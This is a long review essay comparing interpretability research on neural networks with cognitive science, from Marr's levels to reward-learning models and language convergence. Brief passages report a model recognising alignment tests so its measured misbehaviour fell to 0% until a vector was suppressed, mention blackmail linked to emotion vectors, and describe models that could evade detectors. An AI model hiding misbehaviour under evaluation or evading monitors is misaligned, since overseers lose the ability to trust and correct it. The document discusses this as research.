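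They use deception as an example. Following Marr's levels, they would ask what counts as lying for a language model, how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which of its parts do this. They thought most interpretability research had concentrated on the parts and explained comparatively little about what the model is doing when it lies. Newell and Simon had the opposite problem, since they had a program but no account of the parts that carried it out.

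### From behaviour to inner processing

Davies and Khakzar think AI interpretability is ready to repeat the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s, when psychologists turned from behaviourism to mental representations and processes. They compare behaviourism to methods that explain a network's output by its input without revealing what the network did in between. For example, a feature attribution method might highlight the pixels that contributed most to the label "cat". A counterfactual explanation might show how much more income a rejected borrower would have needed for the network to approve the loan.

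"The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability" divides the study of what happens between a network's input and output into semantic interpretation, which covers what the network represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation, which covers the operations it performs on those representations. The distinction is useful because researchers can succeed at one without the other. Hinton found units for nationality and generation but not the rules that combined them. The researchers who found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not trace the steps from desperation to blackmail.

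Algorithmic interpretation was also limited in 2024. Davies and Khakzar knew of no one who had found a circuit in a real-world language model without first having to specify the algorithm they were looking for. Attribution graphs have since made that less necessary. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes but found that it sometimes planned them.

The comparison with psychology is right that systems that behave alike can work differently, so an adequate theory of either a person or a network has to mention inner states. But it gives interpretability too much credit. Cognitive psychologists had to win an argument against behaviourists, who objected in principle to such theories, whereas nobody had forbidden AI researchers to look inside a network. Hinton was doing so in 1986, and Davies and Khakzar acknowledge that studies of individual units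 appeared alongside the first attribution methods for deep networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), connects current work on circuits with the automata that Omlin and Giles extracted in the 1990s.

Cognitive psychologists also changed what a theory could contain more than they changed the evidence, which was still mostly behaviour, such as the response times of Sternberg's students. Interpretability researchers record and alter activations, so their work is closer to neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) makes the same comparison and likens studying models through prompts to behavioural psychology. Finally, the new psychology produced theories that could perform the task they explained, as the Logic Theorist did when it proved theorems. Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs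 run without the network, but few interpretability studies produce anything that does.

Researchers who look inside networks still have reason to study behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, because unusual cases and characteristic errors can be evidence for one algorithm over another. Children's subtraction errors are evidence of this kind.

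### When a part is not yet a mechanism

The main complaint in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) is that many interpretability studies locate a part that affects behaviour and call it a mechanism, without explaining what the part does and how it works with the others. For example, researchers had found that the middle layers of a GPT model carry information about facts, which suggested that editing those layers would be a good way to change a fact. Hase and colleagues later showed that this does not follow. Vilas and colleagues think a step-by-step account of how the model recalls facts might have prevented the mistake.

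They make the same complaint about neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but they understood each part's role better only after someone proposed the steps of the computation.

Vilas and colleagues ask for an explanation at four levels and use factual recall as their example. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation might go as follows.

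1. Define the task. A fact consists of a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an attribute (Paris). Given the first two, the model has to supply the third. The definition should come with a reason why the model does this, such as the need for a chatbot to give true answers.
2. Propose an algorithm. The model might raise the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with both together, then combine the scores and choose the highest.
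3. Identify the basic operations. One candidate is a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern such as "France" and a paired "value" contributes associated information such as "Paris".
4. Find the parts that carry out these operations, such as layers of hidden units or attention heads.

Some invented scores show what the algorithm adds to a list of parts.

| Candidate word | From "France" | From "capital" | From both together | Total |
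|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| French | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the scores that come from "capital" should make "French" win 4 to 3, while removing those that come from "France" should leave "Paris" the winner. Someone who knew only that both parts mattered could not have predicted either result.

Vilas and colleagues also want severe tests, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. Sutter and colleagues' first test was not severe, because their nonlinear maps passed it even on networks with random weights.

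This standard is demanding, but a single study need not meet all of it. Vilas and colleagues accept incomplete accounts as sketches if researchers intend to fill them in. They cite Wang and colleagues' name-choosing circuit as a good example of breaking a task into steps.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take the criticism further by comparing experiments on brains and networks. Ablation can make a component look more or less important than it is. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing normally, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, which makes the region look more important than it is. Ablating the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small made them look less important than they are, because other heads compensated.

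Combining interventions can reveal how such parts are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of the brain signalled which movement was coming. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. The researchers could not have established this by silencing only one side.

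### Explaining a network with a cognitive model

Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that explanations of AI systems should be cognitive models, a form of explanation already used in cognitive science. A cognitive model describes the process that produces a behaviour in mathematical or computational terms. It has to reproduce the behaviour and match the causal structure of the system.

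Older methods usually help researchers either predict a network's behavior or find which part to change, but not both. Suppose a bank trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that scores loan applications. The tree may predict the network's decisions well, but if the network treats women unfairly, the tree does not show which part of the network to change. Or suppose a researcher finds a unit in an image network that responds to pointy ears. Changing that unit may alter what the network does with some pictures of cats, but the finding does not predict how the network will behave in general.

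Budding and Zednik regard induction heads and causal abstraction as promising first examples of cognitive models in AI. Researchers found induction heads by functional analysis. They identified in-context learning as one component of predicting the next word, then looked for the parts of the network responsible for it. In causal abstraction, researchers start with a candidate algorithm. Psychologists often borrow candidate algorithms from engineers who have solved a similar problem, and Budding and Zednik suggest that AI researchers could do the same. But they doubt whether anyone could list the plausible algorithms for something as complex as predicting the next word.

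Their requirement is reasonable but not sufficient. They accept that many of the best cognitive models are neural networks that nobody can interpret. A network that reproduced another network's behaviour and matched its causal structure would then count as an explanation, but McCloskey's objection that an unexplained network is not a theory would still apply to it.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

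Not everyone who calls their research mechanistic wants to recover an algorithm. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word.

| Use of "mechanistic" | Research it covers | Does that research seek the steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finds causal mechanisms that link input to output through a network's internal representations | Usually, for at least part of the process |
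| Broad technical | Describes anything inside a network | Sometimes |
| Narrow cultural | Comes from the community that grew up around the term after 2020 | It depends on the project |
| Broad cultural | Interprets AI of any kind, especially language models | Often not |

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from attribution methods, which then dominated research on image networks. When his colleagues and followers turned to language models, another community had already been analysing such models since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from that older community, complain that the newer one often reinvents its methods and rediscovers its results.

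Some researchers want an even narrower technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify, because identifying them does not explain how the model recognises that a text contains a repeating pattern. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition comes much closer to meeting this definition.

The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" is the closest to cognitive science's goal of recovering algorithms, but it still excludes some people who share that goal. Dawson and Medler explicitly looked for the algorithm of their mushroom network in 1996. They never intervened on the network, so their work is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. A researcher who steers a model with a vector today may be mechanistic in the cultural sense without looking for the steps of an algorithm.

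### How the fields differ

Even where the two fields seek the same kind of explanation, they work under different conditions and for different reasons.

| | Cognitive science | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the inside | Behaviour, with partial recordings from brains | Every weight and activation, for anyone who has the model |
| Freedom to intervene | Limited, especially in people, and sometimes irreversible | Researchers can change any activation and run the same input again |
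| Object of interest | A kind of mind, such as that of people or mice | Usually one trained model or family of models |
| Standard of success | The account predicts the behaviour of new individuals | Interventions have the predicted effects, but there is no agreed standard |
| Main use | Theories of how minds work | Safety and debugging, as well as theories of networks |

The freedom to intervene is the greatest advantage of studying networks. Moore's experimenter changed the machine with every press of a button and could not return it to its earlier state, whereas an interpretability researcher can restore a network's exact state as often as needed. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts concludes that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a fair reply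 to someone who thinks the project is hopeless from the start. But people did not design the algorithms that training produces, and a model that searches the web and uses other software is no longer closed in practice.

Better access also leaves some problems unsolved. Single neurons in the brain often respond to several different things, as units in language models do. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes a network, similar to those that extract features from language models, that separates the activity of dopamine neurons into responses to an event's value and responses to how noticeable it is. Ba still asks whether such components are the true ones. Researchers who study language models have the same doubt about their features, even though they can record all of a model's activity.

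Cognitive science and interpretability study different objects, so they value different results. Sternberg's eight students mattered only as examples of people in general, but a company about to release a model needs to know about that particular model, even if its successor works differently. Interpretability researchers also look for findings that hold across models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that some circuit-level algorithms stay fairly constant as models train and grow, while the parts that carry them out change. Such an algorithm interests both fields, whereas a list of the attention heads involved is mostly useful to someone working on that model.

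Neither field has a simple test of success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, with no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network. This standard is sensible for choosing between a coarser and a finer description of the same process, but it does not help when two descriptions at the same level contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues found many descriptions that conflict in this way.

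### Whether to keep trying for a complete explanation

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the goal of interpretability as something like an extremely precise MRI scan that would fully reveal the workings of an AI model. He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues instead that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars on one exciting method after another, and that none of the findings have lasted.

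In early December 2025, Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, partly agreed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for what they want to achieve with future ones. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have deliberately hidden in a model.

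Their favourite illustration comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders, networks that the field had spent years working on.

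Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a few features, but could not tell how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The team learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

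The team also listed obstacles to a complete account. Features leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. Other parts of a model compensate for ablated ones, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Newer models work through long conversations and use tools, so the process to be explained has become much more complicated. The team called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not say that others should stop pursuing it.

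Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the sparse models of Python code, defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a little information but can easily mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were false. He also argues that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

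Gao thinks the field is making measurable progress. The 26 attention heads in the name-choosing circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. By his account, sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and hidden units. The sparse models' test was also stricter, because Gao and colleagues ablated with averages over all kinds of training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable rather than explaining an existing one. He also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible.

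One critic replied to Gao's post that its goal is unattainable, because answering even a single question about a model with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure in the model that could change the answer. The critic sees little reason to call the approach ambitious if Gao would settle for less than certainty. Another commenter, in the comments collected with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, supports Gao, arguing that if developers keep selecting models that look good to a simple detector, they may end up with models that evade it. A deeper account, in this commenter's view, could help them correct the cause. The pragmatic side recognises a version of this danger, and warns that a lie detector could score well by catching only explicit admissions.

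Another objection, raised in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, so researchers who must justify each project by its effects may miss the most important discoveries. Nanda's team allows research driven by curiosity, but aims to limit each exploration to two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm its value. Two weeks seems very short for a search like the one that uncovered the circles in modular addition.

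The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case gives some support to both sides. The researchers got a useful result without knowing the algorithm. But Nanda's team points out that such an intervention might also make the model behave worse in other ways, so it is hard to be sure it has only stopped the model from recognising tests. An account of how the model recognises a test and acts on it would help settle this, but nobody has one for a model of that size.

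Evidence from 2026 has not settled the dispute. The ambitious approach is still producing results on small networks, such as Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs. Barez and colleagues think models built to be readable may bring the two approaches together, but are unsure whether such models can lead to complete understanding. Work on the largest models has moved towards the pragmatic approach, as the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team show.

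Only future models can test Gao's claim that a deeper understanding will outlast current ones, so none of this evidence bears directly on it. The pragmatic choice is still easy for a safety team to defend, because a vector that exposes misbehaviour before a release is valuable even if nobody can explain it. Such a vector does much less to replace mentalistic descriptions with the steps of an algorithm. Anthropic's researchers could reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's "evaluation awareness", but they still had to describe it as awareness because they did not know how the model distinguishes a test from a real request.

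## 2021 to 2026: from opened networks back to human and animal minds

Some cognitive scientists look inside neural networks to find a theory of the people or animals whose behaviour the networks imitate. They train a network to predict the choices a subject made in an experiment, keeping it small or otherwise easy to interpret. Then they work out its algorithm and test whether that algorithm predicts choices left out of the training data. These researchers accept McCloskey's 1991 objection that a network nobody understands is not a theory, and use the network to look for one.

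Most of this work concerns learning from reward, where a subject repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at different rates. Psychologists have two main kinds of hand-designed theory for such experiments. In reinforcement learning theories, the subject keeps a value for each option and adjusts it after each outcome. In Bayesian theories, the subject estimates how likely each option is to be currently better.

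### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small recurrent networks to individual subjects in six tasks of this kind.

| Task | Subjects | Units in the networks that predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, whose reward rates sometimes swap | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Two options, each usually leading to a different place, with rewards that depend on the place | 4 rats | 2 |
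| The same, but the links between options and places also swap | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three options, with changing reward rates | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 |
| Four options, with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 |
| A first choice that leads to one of two second choices | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 |

Ten mice also did each of the first two tasks. The monkeys, for instance, got a reward 70% of the time from one option and 30% from the other. Once in every block of 80 trials, the rates swapped without warning.

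On each trial, the network receives the subject's previous choice, the place it led to, and whether a reward followed. It updates its hidden units and outputs a probability for each option. A network with two units carries two numbers from one trial to the next, like a handwritten theory that keeps one value for each of two options, but it can update those numbers in many more ways. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the handwritten theories have 2 to 10.

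Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 handwritten theories for the animal tasks, scoring them on trials not used for fitting. The best network outscored every theory on every animal dataset. A network also outscored every theory with the same number of variables, although some of the improvements were small.

The extra weights could have given the networks an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers simulated subjects that followed known reinforcement-learning or Bayesian rules. The networks predicted these subjects' behavior as well as the true rule did, and the best network had as many units as the rule had variables. The networks therefore probably did better on real animals because the animals do something that the handwritten theories leave out, and not because of flexibility alone.

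A network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from a subject before it beat the handwritten theories, but the people had each done only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to match the large one's predictions for that person. In data from one mouse, this approach reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

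### Reading a strategy from a plot

For a network with one unit and two options, a single number describes the whole state:

L = log(probability of option 1 ÷ probability of option 2).

L is zero when the subject is indifferent and about 1.1 when the probability of choosing option 1 is 75%. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after a trial against its value before the trial, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. Where a curve crosses zero, that combination leaves the preference unchanged, so the crossing is a fixed point like those Sussillo and Barak looked for.

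Bayesian and reinforcement learning theories give different plots. On the Bayesian theory, failing to get a reward from option 1 has the same effect as getting one from option 2, so repeated failures lead to a strong preference for the other option, whereas in reinforcement learning they lead to indifference. A reward from an option the subject dislikes changes the preference a lot in reinforcement learning but only slightly in the Bayesian theory. The network fitted to one monkey looked like reinforcement learning on these points. It also had features that none of the handwritten theories had, such as a learning rate that depended on the current preference.

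With two units, the plot has an axis for each unit, and arrows show where each outcome moves the network. In the network for a monkey, the two units behaved roughly like the values of the two options. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an option that yields no reward falls towards zero. In this network it moved towards the value of the *other* option. Ji-An and colleagues wrote this down as a rule:

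- After a reward, multiply the chosen option's value by D and add 1, and lower the other value by a small amount b.
- After no reward, add α × (other value − chosen value) to the chosen option's value, and leave the other value alone.

D and α are between 0 and 1. A fourth number sets how strongly the choices follow the values.

The new rule matters most when a subject tries the option it likes less and gets no reward. Suppose the old rule then moves that option's value halfway to zero, while the new rule moves it halfway to the other option's value. Suppose also that the probability of choosing an option is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its value minus the other option's value.

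| Chosen value, other value | Chance of the same choice before the failure | Afterwards, if the value moves towards zero | Afterwards, if it moves towards the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 88% | 62% | 73% |
| 1, 3 | 12% | 8% | 27% |

In the second row, the ordinary rule makes the monkey even less likely to try the poor option again, while the new rule makes it more likely.

Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to a standard reinforcement-learning model. The modified model predicted the monkey's choices better than versions in which values fade to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that they had interpreted the network correctly, because a rule with four adjustable numbers nearly matched it. It is weaker evidence about monkeys, because they tested the rule on the same experiment it came from.

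Another finding is that, in the task where options lead to places, some rats and mice became indifferent between the options after a reward that followed an unusual transition, instead of preferring one option more. Animals that showed this effect more strongly also tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62). This gives the finding some independent support, because the networks were not fitted to how well the animals did.

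### Keeping the variables separate

Anyone can plot two variables, but five are hard to read if each affects all the others. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), instead built a network that has to pay for the information it uses. It has five variables, and a small network of its own updates each one. Every variable, and every input to an update, passes through a bottleneck that adds random noise. Letting information through a bottleneck adds to the network's error score, so training closes the ones that don't help enough with prediction. The quantity that training minimises is

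prediction error + β × total cost of the information.

They first tried the method on simulated subjects whose algorithm they knew. One subject kept a separate value for each of two options. The trained network left two of its five variables open, and each changed only when the subject chose the matching option. A second subject kept a running average of all its rewards and used it when updating its preference between the options. The network again left two variables open. One depended only on reward, and the other depended on choice, reward and the first variable, as in the subject's algorithm.

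They then fitted the network to the choices of 20 rats picking between two options with drifting reward rates. The best handwritten theory of these rats' behavior has three parts: a fast one that seeks reward, a slower one that repeats earlier choices, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The new networks predicted the choices about as well as this theory, and slightly better when the penalty on information was lowest.

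The variables in the fitted networks depended on the size of the penalty, β. For one rat, β = 0.03 gave a single variable that mixed the tendencies to seek reward and to repeat choices. With β = 0.01, a second, slower variable appeared that reflected only the tendency to repeat choices. With β = 0.003, there was a third, even slower variable that changed how the other two were updated, whereas the slowest part of the handwritten theory influences only the choice itself.

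The method produces a series of theories, each the best available at a given level of complexity, and researchers have to choose among them. They therefore cannot use it alone to tell how many variables the rat has. Miller and colleagues describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses automatically, which scientists then have to test, and they warn that the hypotheses are not guaranteed to match what the brain does.

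### Programs written by a language model

A program is easier to read than even a small network. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate programs to predict a subject's next choice. An evolutionary search repeatedly kept the programs that predicted well and had the language model modify them. For each of three species, the search found a program that predicted choices better than the best existing theory. To check that a program had not merely adapted to particular subjects, the researchers ran the search on half of the subjects and scored the programs on the other half.

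These programs still predicted less well than large networks. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues closed most of that gap with a two-stage search. The first stage optimizes only for accuracy, and its best programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks across five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. But these programs were long and repetitive, and about 13 times as complex as the handwritten theories by a standard measure of code complexity. The second stage simplifies the programs while keeping their accuracy above a chosen floor. With the lowest floor, the programs were simpler on average than the handwritten theories, and nearly all the programs from both stages still predicted better than those theories.

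One of their discoveries concerns people choosing among four options that pay between 1 and 100 points. In the usual theory, each new reward nudges the chosen option's value up or down. In the discovered programs, the latest reward replaces the old value, and the values of the other three options drift towards the recent average reward.

Suppose someone chooses option A twice, earning 80 points and then 50. In the usual theory, the 80 still adds to A's value, so a larger first reward makes a third choice of A more likely. In the new theory, the 50 has replaced it. The 80 now affects only the average, where it raises the values of the *other* options, so a larger first reward makes switching more likely. Kasenberg and colleagues found the effect that the new theory predicts in the data.

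Nobody had noticed this pattern before, so the programs are useful even if the brain works differently. However, the pattern was already in the data that guided the search. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a new experiment would be a harder test.

Although the programs look tidy, they also need careful reading. They contain familiar names such as "learning rate" because the language model learned them from the literature, but a variable may not do what its name suggests. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for this task, they thought the chosen option's value changed gradually. They had to remove parts of the programs automatically to find that simply replacing the value worked just as well.

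All these theories come from behaviour, which may fit several algorithms, as Sternberg's response times did. Brain recordings can help distinguish between them. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to make the same characteristic errors as people and animals in a cognitive task. The networks' dynamics matched qualitative features of recordings from macaques. Because the training used behaviour, the recordings were a separate check. Recordings could also test Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for monkeys. Earlier theories treated the appeal of a new picture as part of its expected reward, but the programs track novelty separately, which predicts separate brain signals for novelty and expected reward.

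### Centaur and the charge that it explains nothing

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took the opposite approach with Centaur. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the theories psychologists had designed for that kind of task. Its predictions also remained accurate when an experiment's cover story or structure changed.

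Critics object that a prediction from an unknown algorithm doesn't explain anything. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can reproduce people's behaviour while using different representations or a different search strategy. Kasenberg and colleagues criticise researchers who build such models for aiming for prediction first and relying on the "somewhat speculative" hope that later analysis will bring understanding.

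One experiment strengthens the objection. Researchers stripped the transcripts of information that people need to do the task properly, and Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the psychologists' theories did. Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one, rather than from working through the task as a person would.

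One reply is that a model that fits many experiments is less likely to owe its success to a quirk of any one of them. Shah and colleagues accept this and give Centaur as an example of such breadth. But breadth doesn't reveal the steps that produce the behavior.

An accurate predictor can help people find a theory. If Centaur can predict choices that a handwritten theory can't, the theory is missing a pattern in those choices. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way in an experiment where people chose between two products that several experts had rated. They began with a simple rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly, and found that people had often followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighs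 the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

The theory here is the revised rule, which anyone can read and test. Critics are right that Centaur itself is not a theory of how people choose, but that is a poor reason not to use it.

### Whether people and language models should converge

Researchers who study reward learning fit their networks to a subject's choices, but nobody fits language models to the steps people go through when they speak or read. To learn about those steps from a language model's algorithm, we need some other reason to expect the two to be similar.

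The usual reason to expect neural networks and minds to work in similar ways is Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Using language is very hard, so people and language models probably do it in similar ways. The match between image networks and monkeys' brains gives the argument some support in vision.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point to similar signs in language. In "What did Mary buy?", "what" stands for the thing bought but comes at the start of the sentence. The same happens with "the book" in "the book that Mary bought". Many linguists analyse the two constructions together, and researchers who intervened on the internal states of language models found that the models also process such constructions with shared machinery. Other studies have found grammatical representations that carry over from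 one language to another.

Other evidence suggests that the same task can still lead to different algorithms. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network to earn as much reward as possible in the task where options lead to places. The trained network behaved much like a Bayesian agent, unlike the animals that did the same task. This is not a serious problem for the contravariance principle, because the task is easy, so it should allow several solutions.

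A more relevant case is turning statements into questions. From "The dog can swim" we get "Can the dog swim?", and a learner could infer that either the first auxiliary verb or the main one moves to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking can swim". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?", while moving the main one gives the correct "Can the dog that is barking swim?" Futrell and Mahowald describe one study in which recurrent networks learned the wrong kind of rule, based on word order, and a later one in which networks trained on the same examples with a different objective learned the right kind. What a network learns therefore depends on its training objective as well as its data.

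In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three language models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 unfinished sentences that people had also completed. One was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people finished with "hive" or "swarm". The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar (correlation 0.92). To see how the models arrived at their predictions, the researchers applied each model's last step to its earlier layers, which showed what the model would have predicted at each layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply in the last layer, whereas in Pythia they rose gradually.

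Similar predictions can come from different algorithms, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to read words in and to write them out, while Pythia uses two separate tables. The researchers themselves think that the way Pythia encodes words probably explains its gradual change. The three models may therefore take similar steps but store the results in different formats.

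### Resnik's aliens

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, doubts the convergence argument for language. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and who let us probe their brains. He asks why anyone would expect their mechanisms to match ours. Recognising objects may be a single hard problem, but in his view language is hard partly because it consists of very different subproblems. Different systems could presumably solve these subproblems and combine the solutions in different ways. He also notes that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

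Futrell and Mahowald answer that psychologists have exaggerated the division into subproblems. They cite evidence that people use grammar and meaning together while reading instead of finishing one before starting the other. If so, language may be more like vision than Resnik allows. They also think the aliens would be worth studying even if their mechanisms were different. Similarly, dolphin scientists who could examine sharks would learn which of their assumptions about hunting were wrong, and whether some more abstract description fits both animals.

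The second answer is convincing, but accepting it means conceding much of what Resnik wanted. The dolphins would learn from the sharks that hunting doesn't require echoes, but not how dolphins themselves hunt.

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show one way something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that really produces it. They think language models already provide the first kind. For example, some linguists hold that nobody could learn certain kinds of grammar without an innate constraint. A language model that learned such a grammar without the constraint would be a counterexample, whether or not it learned the way a child does.

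The amount of training data complicates even this more modest use. Current models are trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears, so a linguist can reply that the constraint is necessary for a learner with as little data as a child. Some researchers have begun to address this objection by training models on amounts of text closer to what children hear.

### What would show a shared algorithm

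Suzuki and Sugawara require more for a how-actually explanation. The model must process the same type of input as people do, broadly predict their behaviour, and have an internal structure that corresponds to the brain's at some suitable level of abstraction. They argue that current language models don't meet these requirements. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is a similar standard, which requires the model to go through the same steps as people do.

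People and language models could choose between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinets" in at least two ways. One algorithm records that the subject is singular at "key" and keeps that record until the verb. Another doesn't record this, and instead searches back from the verb for a noun that could be its subject. Either algorithm could explain why people sometimes say "are" by mistake, because "cabinets" could overwrite the record or the search could find the wrong noun.

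Researchers could first find out which algorithm the model uses. If it looks back to "key" when it reaches the verb, changing the activations at "key" just before then should change the verb. If it has already copied the note to a later position, the change should have no effect.

The algorithm must then predict something new about people, such as which sentences cause the most mistakes or where readers slow down, and its prediction should differ from the rival algorithm's. Shah and colleagues stress this contrast because a match between people and a single model shows only that the model is a possible explanation. Ideally, the researchers would run the same test on a model known to keep a note. If people search, that model should fail to match them.

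Brain recordings could provide a third kind of evidence. If people keep a note of the subject's number, a signal for "singular" should last from "key" until the verb. If they look back instead, signals for "key", and sometimes for "cabinets", should return when they reach the verb. Futrell and Mahowald cite recent work that relates the design of transformers to psychologists' theories of working memory during reading, so looking back is a reasonable candidate for both people and transformers. They also warn that a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't there, as Sutter and colleagues showed with random networks. And they doubt that either brains or language models contain circuits that follow an algorithm exactly.

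The most direct evidence would come from changing the same step in both the network and the brain. Miller and colleagues describe how to do this with rats. Researchers would set one of the fitted network's variables to zero on certain trials, silence the neurons that seem to carry it on the same kind of trials, and see whether the rat's choices change as the network's do. They can rarely interfere with a human brain this precisely, so for language they will have to rely mostly on behaviour and recordings.
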